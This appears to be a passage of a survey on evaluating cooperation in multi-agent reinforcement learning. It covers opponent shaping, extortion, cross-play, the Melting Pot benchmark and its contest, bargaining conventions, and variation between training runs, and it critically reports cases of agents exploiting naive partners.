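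The difference can be much larger in a repeated game. Against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.6, the best deviation, alternating between defection and cooperation, gains 0.125 per round. The tit-for-tat player's payoffs alternate between 0 and 5, starting with 0, so its discounted average falls from 3 to 1.875. This loss of 1.125 is nine times the deviator's gain.

The gap between two agents' payoffs is a poor guide to how well either one plays. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports tournaments between its own method, DUOS, and several others. In the Stag Hunt, DUOS earned more than its opponent in every pairing but had only the fifth-highest average among seven methods. A player can earn more than its opponent in this game only by defecting against a cooperator, which earns less than mutual cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had the highest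 average of nine methods, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings.

### Loss compared with what?

An agent's vulnerability to exploitation is how much it loses when its partner takes advantage of it, so measuring it requires a benchmark payoff. One candidate is the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Another is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does, which is 1.

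An unconditional cooperator gets 0 against a constant defector, which is below both its guarantee and the payoff from cooperation. The tit-for-tat player averages 1.875, well above its guarantee but well below the payoff from cooperation, so comparing payoffs only with the guarantee misses this milder exploitation. Two constant defectors each get exactly their guarantee, which is 2 less than the payoff from cooperation. Using the cooperative payoff as the benchmark therefore counts their failure to cooperate as exploitation, even though neither has taken advantage of the other.

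The result also depends on the partner's aim. A hostile partner minimizes the agent's payoff, while a best responder maximizes its own. In a zero-sum game these are the same policy. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat agent gets a payoff of 0.9 against a hostile partner, which defects, and 3 against a best responder, which cooperates.

Some papers use "exploitability" for other quantities. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* trains an exploiter against DUOS and subtracts from its payoff what a reference policy would earn against DUOS. In the prisoner's dilemma the reference policy is tit-for-tat, so the result measures the exploiter's advantage over tit-for-tat, not DUOS's loss. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, average how much a fixed set of adversaries earns above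 a "fair" payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff from mutual cooperation. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure the worst case. The average can also be zero when one adversary succeeds, if another falls equally far short of the fair payoff. Lower scores count as better, so an agent that always defects gets a better score against a constant defector (−2) than an agent that scores zero.

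### Four test partners

Researchers can learn more about an agent by testing it with several partners. A constant defector tests whether the agent protects itself, and an unconditional cooperator tests whether it exploits a partner that never retaliates. A best responder tests whether the agent makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner. A copy of the agent tests whether two such agents can cooperate.

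The table shows what three familiar policies earn per round in a long prisoner's dilemma without discounting.

| Agent's policy | Constant defector | Unconditional cooperator | Best responder | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each test fails to separate some of these policies. Tit-for-tat cannot be distinguished from always defecting when the partner is a constant defector, or from always cooperating when each policy plays a copy of itself. When the partner always cooperates, the policy that exploits it scores highest. Only a best responder singles out tit-for-tat, but a best responder is the hardest partner to construct in a gridworld.

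### BRS and POLA in the Coin Game

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) used all four partners to compare two opponent-shaping methods. Opponent shaping takes the partner's learning into account, whereas a naive learner updates its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, a naive learner changes θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA, an opponent-shaping method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's next naive learning step. A LOLA agent therefore favours changes to its own policy that lead its partner to learn behaviour that benefits the LOLA agent.

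POLA (2022) adapts this idea so that the result does not depend on how a network encodes its policy, and can learn reciprocity in the Coin Game. But it anticipates only a few of its partner's learning steps, so a partner that keeps optimizing may find a weakness. Aghajohari and colleagues' method, BRS, trains an agent against a "detective", a network that receives information about the agent's behaviour and approximates the best response to it. BRS agents also train with copies of themselves.

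For the best-responder test, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game against the agent before choosing each move. Games lasted 50 steps on a 3-by-3 board.

| Agent | Return against a constant defector | Result against tree search | Return with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | −0.31 | – | 0.34 |
| BRS | −0.11 | Both cooperate fully | 0.33 |
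| POLA | −0.03 | Tree search gains by defecting | 0.23 |

Two players that take every coin they can reach have an expected return of 0. POLA comes close to this return against the constant defector, so it retaliates more strongly than BRS. Yet tree search earned more by sometimes defecting against POLA than it would have by always cooperating. Both findings can hold because constant defection is only one way to deviate, as the tit-for-tat example at γ = 0.6 showed.

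POLA does better in the first column, and BRS does better in the other two. The average of the two numerical columns is 0.11 for BRS and 0.10 for POLA, but POLA's average is higher if the constant defector gets more than 56 per cent of the weight. Which method is better depends on which partners the agent will meet, so it can't be determined from any single column.

The evidence that POLA can be exploited is also stronger than the evidence that BRS cannot. Tree search found a profitable deviation against POLA. It found none against BRS, but one may still exist. The test also resembles how BRS was trained, and the BRS results come from only three seeds.

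### Extortion

An agent can exploit a partner that is responding as well as it can. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose a fixed linear relationship on the two players' long-run average payoffs, s₁ and s₂. An extortion policy enforces

s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1)

where 1 is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is greater than 1. At χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point its partner gains. One policy that does this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only its partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

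The partner's best response is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then defects in 4 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner defects in protest, both payoffs fall. The partner's average of 1.91 is still above its guarantee of 1, so a vulnerability measure based on the guarantee would not detect the extortion.

The extortioner earns 1, 3.73, 3.73 and 1 against the four test partners. It does at least as well as tit-for-tat with every partner except a copy of itself, where both end up defecting permanently. An evaluation that omits the copy would therefore rank the extortioner above tit-for-tat.

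Aghajohari and colleagues found this problem when they removed self-play from BRS. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to defect first and then copy their partner's last action. This strategy exploits a rational partner, which will accept the first defection to secure later cooperation, but two agents that both use it defect in every round. In the Coin Game, agents trained without self-play also learned policies that resembled extortion and did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

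### High scores against naive learners

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats each whole episode as one move in a larger game. After each episode, the partner learns and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next one. M-FOS learns to maximize its total reward over many episodes, so it can give up reward early to influence what its partner learns.

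In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The table gives average payoffs over 100 learning steps.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
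| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 | −2.18 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

LOLA improves the naive learner's payoff as well as its own. M-FOS gets a much higher payoff but leaves the learner with less than the learner could guarantee by always defecting. Fixed extortion can't push a best responder that low. M-FOS can do this to the naive learner partly because the learner improves gradually. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative, then switches between extorting it and defecting.

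Selecting results by the agent's own score can favour exploitation. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimization methods and reported the better result for M-FOS in each pairing. Against LOLA, one version reached near-perfect cooperation, with −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA. The other version scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09. They reported this second result, which is the one in the table, because M-FOS scored higher, although the pair's total was lower.

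Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS into Shaper, a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. They compared Shaper with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, a related method without memory, by having each play the Coin Game against naive learners. For this comparison, they trained M-FOS with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random variations of it.

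| Method | Own return | Partner's return | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 | 9.61 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 | 7.98 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 | 0.86 |
| Two naive learners | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

M-FOS has the lowest own return of the three shaping methods. But it is the only one whose partner does better than that partner would with another naive learner, and the combined return of its pair is more than four times that of either other pair. Shaper exploited partners that had learned to take only their own coins, and kept them cooperating by occasionally cooperating too. The flaw in the Coin Game makes it hard to tell how sophisticated Shaper had to be to do this.

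Exploitation is a feature of particular trained policies and can't be inferred from an algorithm's name. In Lu and colleagues' own Coin Game experiment, M-FOS earned 44.26 while its naive partner lost 24.62. By contrast, Shaper benefited both agents in the gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, one of the "in the Matrix" games. It earned 22.44 and its partner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. Shaper took most of the "defect" coins early, which left its partner with "cooperate" coins and a chance to learn that cooperation is rewarded.

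### Should exploiting a naive learner count against an agent?

Exploiting a naive learner is a success if a researcher claims only that an agent is good at maximizing its own reward. A researcher who claims that the method promotes cooperation also has to report the partner's return.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show that the total payoff can rise even when one agent exploits the other. They trained pairs of small language models with reinforcement learning to play repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners earned 1.00 each. When one agent was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10, so the total roughly doubled while the partner lost nine-tenths of its payoff. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, shaping raised both agents' average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96.

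A useful baseline for the partner is what it would have earned with another naive learner. One could then subtract λ points from the agent's score for every point its partner falls below that baseline. In Khan and colleagues' Coin Game results, Shaper's partner falls 3.61 below the baseline and the Good Shepherd's partner 4.43, so M-FOS ranks first whenever λ is above about 0.52. No value of λ is neutral, so it is better to report both returns and the baseline and let readers choose their own λ.

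Some objectives penalize an agent for being exploited but not for exploiting others. Arumugam and colleagues warn that reward-maximizing training can lead agents to exploit weaker opponents, yet their exploitability penalty counts only what adversaries gain from the agent. A separate penalty for lost welfare covers some of the harm the agent does. But in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, defecting against a cooperator lowers the total payoff by only 1, while the victim loses 3.

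An agent that exploits naive learners may still be able to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, while the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than the payoff from mutual defection. Two DUOS agents averaged 2.93 each, close to the payoff from full cooperation. Testing DUOS with only one of these partners would have missed either its exploitation or its cooperation.

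### When the partner also learns or shapes

Shaping works through the partner's learning, so tests with frozen policies can miss it. By the end of training against DUOS, naive learners cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learners cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The final policy could exploit a cooperative partner, but producing one required DUOS to change its behaviour as the partner learned.

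Khan and colleagues tested how Shaper responds when its partner stops learning. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, Shaper averaged −0.8 against a naive learner that stopped learning after two episodes, while a version without memory of earlier episodes averaged −1.25. Memory allowed Shaper to detect that trying to influence its partner was no longer useful and switch to the best response.

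The results change even more when both agents are shapers. In the tournament with DUOS, M-FOS averaged 3.88 against a naive learner, but M-FOS and Shaper averaged 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, not far above the payoff for mutual defection. In Chicken, each earned about 3.9 against a naive learner by refusing to swerve. Against each other they usually crashed, and neither averaged more than 0.26.

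An agent that exploits naive learners can also do badly against a copy of itself. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of Chicken where a crash gives each player a reward of −100. Against a naive learner, LOLA scored 0.94 out of a possible 1 by driving straight, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because each modelled the other as a naive learner that would give way. In Khan and colleagues' gridworld prisoner's dilemma, the Good Shepherd similarly scored 16.16 with a naive learner and 0 with a copy of itself.

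In their main experiments, Garcia Segura and colleagues paired shapers with naive learners and varied how likely the learners were to cooperate at the start of training. The shapers exploited the learners in every case, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually cooperative beginner. Because the partner was always a naive learner, these experiments provide little evidence about how two shapers would treat each other.

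*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* covers more kinds of partner, including naive learners, rival shapers, copies of DUOS and agents trained to exploit it. Training against these exploiters reduced the measured exploitability of DUOS in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. The same training made no clear difference to DUOS's tournament score in the prisoner's dilemma, which rose by 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.19). In the Coin Game, DUOS learned to update its policy almost exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner, so its results there are not evidence of shaping.

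## Does cooperation survive a change of partners?

Agents that train together meet only the situations they produce together, so they can come to rely on habits that outsiders don't share. For example, two agents that repeatedly pass each other in a corridor do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. Once one habit takes hold, learning strengthens it, because an agent that departs from it collides with its partner. By the end of training the two never collide, but neither has had any reason to watch which side the other takes. If either agent met a partner that had learned to keep to the opposite side, they would collide every time.

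### Cross-play and joint policy correlation

Researchers look for such habits by comparing agents' average performance in self-play and in cross-play, where partners come from separate training runs. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* presents the results in a joint policy correlation matrix. The cell in row i and column j gives the average total return when player 1 comes from run i and player 2 from run j. The diagonal cells show self-play, and the rest show cross-play.

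The matrix below is for four runs of the corridor game, where each player earns 1 if the two pass each other and 0 if they collide. The agents in runs 1, 2 and 4 learned to keep left, and those in run 3 learned to keep right.

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 | Player 2 from run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 from run 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
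| Player 1 from run 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every run scores perfectly in self-play, but 6 of the 12 cross-play pairs fail. We should also expect half of the pairs to fail over many runs if each run is equally likely to settle on either side.

The average proportional loss summarizes the matrix in one number. If D is the average of the diagonal cells and O is the average of the rest, the loss is (D − O)/D, which here is (2 − 1)/2 = 50 per cent. The full matrix is more informative. A block of high scores, such as the one for runs 1, 2 and 4, suggests that those runs share a convention. If a single row is low apart from its diagonal cell, that run's player 1 works badly with partners from other runs. If all the cross-play scores are low, either every run has its own convention or the agents can't cope with any unfamiliar partner.

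In Laser Tag, a gridworld where agents score by tagging each other with a beam, independent learners lost about 34 per cent of their reward on one small map when paired with new partners. A method that trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones reduced the loss to 5.5 per cent. There was no such loss in Gathering, presumably because agents there don't need to coordinate.

A small loss in cross-play is not evidence of cooperation. If all the agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the loss is zero because they do equally badly with every partner. The total return also doesn't show how a loss is divided between the players. If cross-play turns mutual cooperation (3 each) into exploitation (0 and 5), the loss is only 17 per cent, although one agent's return falls from 3 to 0. If it leads to mutual defection (1 each), the loss is 67 per cent. Researchers should therefore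 report each player's return as well as the total.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Cross-play between runs of one algorithm covers a narrow range of partners, since those runs may share habits too. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite that tests agents with many kinds of partners. The original version had 21 environments for two to sixteen players and more than 80 test scenarios. Each scenario combines an environment, called a substrate, with a background population of ready-made agents. Users of the suite may train their agents in the environment for as long as they like, but never with the background population.

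The designers trained the background agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for particular events in the game, and combined the resulting behaviours with short scripts. For example, one background agent in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

The agents under test are called focal agents. If a scenario has m of them, and Rᵢ is the expected return of agent i, their score is

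focal score = (sum of Rᵢ over the focal agents) / m

The policies are frozen, although agents with a memory can still adjust to their partners within an episode. Scenarios come in three modes:

| Mode | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly focal agents | Whether a group's cooperation withstands a few strangers |
| Visitor | Mostly background agents | Whether newcomers can recognize and follow the conventions of others |
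| Universalization | Copies of a single focal agent | How well the group does if everyone behaves like this agent |

Universalization exposes agents that depend on a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up and do well as a group, with three only cleaning, which is just enough for apples to grow, and four only harvesting. Seven copies of any one of these agents would get no apples, because either nobody would clean or nobody would harvest. Specialists can fail in the other modes too, because the evaluator draws each focal agent independently from the trained group. If all seven players were drawn this way, fewer than three would be cleaners 36 per cent of the time.

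Leibo and colleagues tested the OPRE algorithm in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where agents have to keep two chemical reaction cycles running. OPRE did well in self-play and with background agents but had low universalization scores.

### Training on the group's reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE), once on individual reward and once on common reward. Overall, the agents trained on common reward had lower focal scores than those trained on individual reward, even though they might seem better candidates for a test of cooperation.

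The clearest evidence comes from gridworld versions of the Stag Hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players benefit from choosing the same option but disagree about which is better. In both, A3C and OPRE agents did about equally well in self-play whichever reward they had trained on. With background agents, those trained on common reward scored closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that nobody in these agents' training group had a reason to defect, so the agents learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

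A low focal score is weak evidence about robustness when the self-play score was also low. Some agents failed to learn the game because common reward makes learning harder. Clean Up was an important exception to the pattern, since only agents trained on common reward did significantly better than random there. Each algorithm had only one training run per environment and type of reward, so the general tendency is more reliable than the result for any particular game.

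### What the focal score leaves out

The focal score excludes the background agents' returns, so an agent can raise it by harming them. The table shows average payoffs in a long, undiscounted prisoner's dilemma, with the focal agent's payoff first.

| Background agent | Focal agent always defects | Focal agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
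| Plays tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A focal agent scores higher by defecting against a background agent that always cooperates, but this leaves the background agent with nothing. Against a tit-for-tat agent, the focal agent scores higher by cooperating. If a share q of the background population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate, a focal agent that defects averages 5 − 4q and one that plays tit-for-tat averages 3, so the defector ranks higher only if q is below one-half. The evaluator's choice of background agents therefore determines which focal agent appears more cooperative.

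Leibo and colleagues proposed the background agents' average return as a secondary measure. On average, it was higher when the focal agents had trained on common reward, with exceptions mainly in the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, which these agents had not learned to play well. Some of the behavior that lowered their focal score therefore benefited other players. In the gridworld version of Chicken, agents trained on common reward greatly increased the background agents' average return but made its distribution slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent found a cooperator to exploit.

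### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when people optimized for the focal score in a 2023 contest. The contest attracted more than 600 participants, who had to supply agents for four environments: Clean Up; Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena; Allelopathic Harvest, where players prefer different colours of berry but benefit from planting the same one; and Territory: Rooms, where players claim areas of the map.

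Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organizers ranked them on 51 others. The organizers scaled the scores so that the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0* scored 1. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored above 1. The test was not entirely new, because teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios during a practice phase and could revise their agents in response.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each environment, including a way to distinguish focal agents from background agents, instead of using learned policies. Teams with high focal scores often left the background agents with low returns, especially if they used hand-written rules. In one recorded Territory game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

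The organizers wanted to measure how well agents achieve their goals while also promoting social welfare. They chose scenarios where agents could do both, but agents did not have to do both to rank well. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare. They also regretted averaging scores across environments, because the top two teams excelled in a few and did very badly in others.

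### Did high scores go with prosocial ability?

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated an ability profile for each entry to find out what it was good at. The organizers had labelled every scenario with the cooperative demands it placed on agents. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of 16 such labels: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, behaving prosocially towards newcomers, acting as a visitor and coping with time pressure. They dropped duplicates and any demand that was not associated with lower scores.

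Their model gives each entry an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand j, and a base chance ρ that applies when a demand is absent. On a scale from 0 to 1, an entry's expected score is the product of seven factors, one per demand:

- θⱼ if the scenario includes demand j
- ρ if it does not

If ρ is 0.95 and a scenario has two demands for which the entry's abilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the expected score is 0.95⁵ × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.37. With no demands, it is 0.95⁷ = 0.70. The researchers describe ρ as the probability of success when no demands are present, but in their formula that probability is ρ⁷. Small differences in ρ therefore have a large effect on the score. At ρ = 0.9, the expected score with no demands falls to 0.48.

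Higher-scoring entries did not consistently have greater prosocial ability. They had greater estimated ability on some demands, but some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and behaving well towards newcomers. Teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure did not clearly separate the entries. The most consistent difference was that the top entries had a higher base chance. Tešić and colleagues suggest that these entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help. General skill at the games could produce the same result.

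The individual profiles are less certain than this broad finding. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the researchers interpreted profiles only for entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. The model also does not account for a scenario's environment, although the leading teams' results varied widely between environments. An entry's estimated ability to reciprocate may therefore partly reflect skill at the games that required it.

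A more basic problem is that the abilities are estimated from focal scores, so the profiles show the conditions under which an entry earned high returns, but not whether its partners benefited. An entry that did well by attacking background agents in a scenario labelled "reciprocity" would appear to be good at reciprocating.

### Several ways to cooperate

In the corridor game, the players don't care which side they use as long as they agree. Cooperation is harder to transfer when there are several good outcomes and the players prefer different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call such a game a bargaining problem. More precisely, it has several equilibria that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off, and the players rank these equilibria differently.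 Their simplest example is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by choosing differently from the other, so this is not a social dilemma. But the players can reasonably disagree about which option to choose. Bach gives the highest total (5) and Stravinsky the highest minimum (2). If both follow the same coin toss, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of payoffs (4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed choice). So each arrangement is best by some standard measure of welfare. If the payoffs were symmetric, the coin toss would maximize all three measures.

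Suppose half of a large number of training runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky. In self-play, every pair matches in every round, and the two players' average payoffs are 3 and 1.5. In cross-play, a quarter of the pairs match on Bach, a quarter match on Stravinsky and half get nothing. The averages therefore fall by half, to 1.5 and 0.75, even though the agents within each run cooperated perfectly.

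In a March 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues found almost the same loss with 40 runs of LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. The agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. In self-play, most pairs settled on one of three patterns: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between the two. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated with each other.

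### When both agents are trying to be fair

A researcher who trains agents to maximize one measure of welfare may not know which measure other researchers have chosen. To study this, Stastny and colleagues took Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent, whose cooperative policy maximizes the players' total reward, and adapted it to use any measure of welfare. They trained some agents on the total reward and others on the total minus a penalty for inequality. The table shows average payoffs per round in Bach or Stravinsky over 40 runs.

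| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximize the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximize the total, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalize inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalize inequality, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changing partners had almost no effect if both agents used the same measure of welfare, but agents with different measures earned nothing because one kept choosing Bach and the other kept choosing Stravinsky. Punishment was not the cause, since neither agent treated the mismatch as a defection.

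The results somewhat overstate how well agents with the same measure cooperate. In Bach or Stravinsky, some runs trained to maximize the total settled on Stravinsky instead of Bach, and the researchers discarded them, according to the published paper. Including those runs in cross-play would have produced more mismatches.

Punishment did occur in Stastny and colleagues' variant of the Coin Game, which is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Two coins appear at a time. Players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the same colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. The players earn the highest total reward by always collecting the cooperation coin. To divide the reward more equally, the better-off player must sometimes let the other take a disagreement coin.

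If the better-off player maximizes the total and the other wants a more equal division, conflict develops as follows:

1. The worse-off player takes a disagreement coin, as its idea of fairness allows.
2. The better-off player compares this with the action that would maximize the total and counts the difference as a gain from defecting.
3. Once it detects a defection, it stops cooperating and acts to minimize its partner's reward.
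4. The worse-off player's idea of fairness doesn't include this punishment, so it may classify the punishment as a defection and punish in return.

Both agents can end up with almost no reward even though neither learned to exploit the other. A researcher who saw only the punishments might conclude that one of them had defected.

Stastny and colleagues scored these pairs on a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result by either measure of welfare. Pairs with different measures scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles but 0.92 when the roles were reversed, probably because only the worse-off player has disagreement coins to claim. If that player maximizes the total, it never claims them, and its partner's policy of sharing causes no conflict. Evaluators should therefore test agents from different runs in both roles, because an average over the two would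 hide this difference.

### Flexibility and its cost

The researchers also built flexible agents, which accept more than one measure of welfare. If a flexible agent detects that its partner's behaviour fits another measure on its list, it picks again at random from the list instead of punishing the partner. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 when the agent that maximized the total was made flexible, and to 0.69 when the other agent was made flexible instead.

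However, others can take advantage of an agent's flexibility. In the working draft, agents playing Bach or Stravinsky first announce which measures they accept, then follow one that both announced. If both accept either measure, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. If player 1 insists on the highest total while player 2 stays flexible, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 insists on equality while player 1 stays flexible, both get 2. Each player can gain by being less flexible, but if both insist, both get nothing. In the corridor game, players lose nothing by being flexible because they don't mind which side they use.

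Stability and transfer can conflict even if agents are free to coordinate in other ways. Suppose player 1 comes from a run in equilibrium on Bach and player 2 from a run in equilibrium on Stravinsky. Player 1 can't earn more than 2, the payoff of the original player 1 in the Stravinsky run, because otherwise that player could have gained by switching to the same policy. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't earn more than 1, the payoff of the original player 2 in the Bach run. The mixed pair's total is therefore at most 3, compared with 5 and 4 in the original runs. Either player can exceed its limit only if at least one of the original pairs was not in equilibrium.

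### Missing ability or missing convention?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret poor cross-play results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which describes a successor to the Melting Pot contest, assumes that evaluations of cooperative agents should focus on new social settings, especially those with unfamiliar partners. On this view, agents that cooperate only with their training partners have not learned the ability that matters. Stastny and colleagues show that agents can also fail because they lack a shared convention, and argue that this should be treated differently from defection. For example, two competent drivers from countries that drive on different sides of the road would crash if neither adjusted.

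Either kind of failure disproves a claim that the agents' cooperation transfers to the partners tested. The distinction matters for what to do next. If agents lack only a convention, their developers may be able to agree on one. If the agents can't respond to an unfamiliar partner at all, they need different training. Several controls help to separate these explanations:

| Control | If only a convention is missing | If the ability is missing |
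|---|---|---|
| Pair agents from runs that settled on the same outcome | They cooperate | They still fail |
| Use the algorithm in a game with one obvious way to cooperate | Cross-play succeeds | Cross-play fails |
| Add a scripted partner that follows the agent's own convention but moves in unfamiliar ways | They cooperate | They still fail |
| Allow a period of adaptation | The agent recovers quickly | It recovers no faster than an untrained agent |

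The results of Stastny and colleagues are consistent with cooperation failing because agents lack a shared convention, since agents did cooperate with new partners when both used the same measure of welfare, and in the prisoner's dilemma. The pricing agents' high prices, by contrast, collapsed even when researchers re-matched agents that had settled at the same price. These agents may still have lacked a shared convention for responding to other prices, so matching agents by their usual outcome doesn't rule out every disagreement.

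An agent that keeps learning during an adaptation test may acquire the ability to adapt during the test itself. Comparing it with an untrained agent shows how much of the recovery comes from earlier training. If only one agent adapts, it can switch to its partner's convention, but if both switch at the same moment, they may exchange conventions and fail again. If each picks one of the two conventions at random after every failure, the chance that they still disagree halves with each attempt, to about 3 per cent after five. The partner should also be willing to cooperate, because the best adaptation to a partner that always defects is to defect.

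Agents can also adapt without further training if they have a memory. In a Melting Pot episode of 1,000 steps, a visitor has time to observe what the residents do and change its behaviour. Comparing its early and late returns could reveal this adaptation, although the researcher would need to allow for changes in the environment, such as apples running out.

In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that stores examples of how other agents behave, retrieves relevant ones during play and uses them to adjust its own policy network. They report that it outperformed earlier methods with unfamiliar teammates and opponents in three benchmark suites, including Melting Pot. However, their test setting can change the environment and the task as well as the other agents.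 A test of whether an agent can adopt a new partner's convention would have to change only the partner.

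## How can learning algorithms be compared fairly?

The same learning algorithm can produce different agents each time it runs, so a claim that one algorithm produces more cooperation than another is broader than a claim about particular trained agents. The comparison also depends on what the agents could observe, how long researchers tuned and trained them, which rewards the researchers counted, and which partners they chose for the agents.

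### Variation between training runs

Suppose algorithm A ends with a cooperation rate of 50 per cent in each of ten runs, while algorithm B ends at 95 per cent in five runs and 5 per cent in the other five. Both average 50 per cent, but B's agents have probably settled into one of two equilibria, depending on the run, and the average doesn't describe either of them.

A confidence interval for the mean doesn't reveal the difference. As Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it shows how precisely we know the mean, not how much the runs differ. With 100 runs of B, split in the same way, the 95 per cent interval would extend from about 41 to 59 per cent, and none of the runs would fall within it.

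The standard deviation can also mislead. If 70 per cent of runs end at 95 per cent cooperation and the rest at 5 per cent, the mean is 68 and the standard deviation 41. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 27 to 109 per cent, which leaves out every failed run and includes impossible rates. Tanaka and Mahmood found a similar problem when they trained two single-agent algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of the runs of one algorithm, PPO, failed, and those failures lay more than one standard deviation below the mean. Across all the tasks, only about a third of the results were compatible with a normal distribution.

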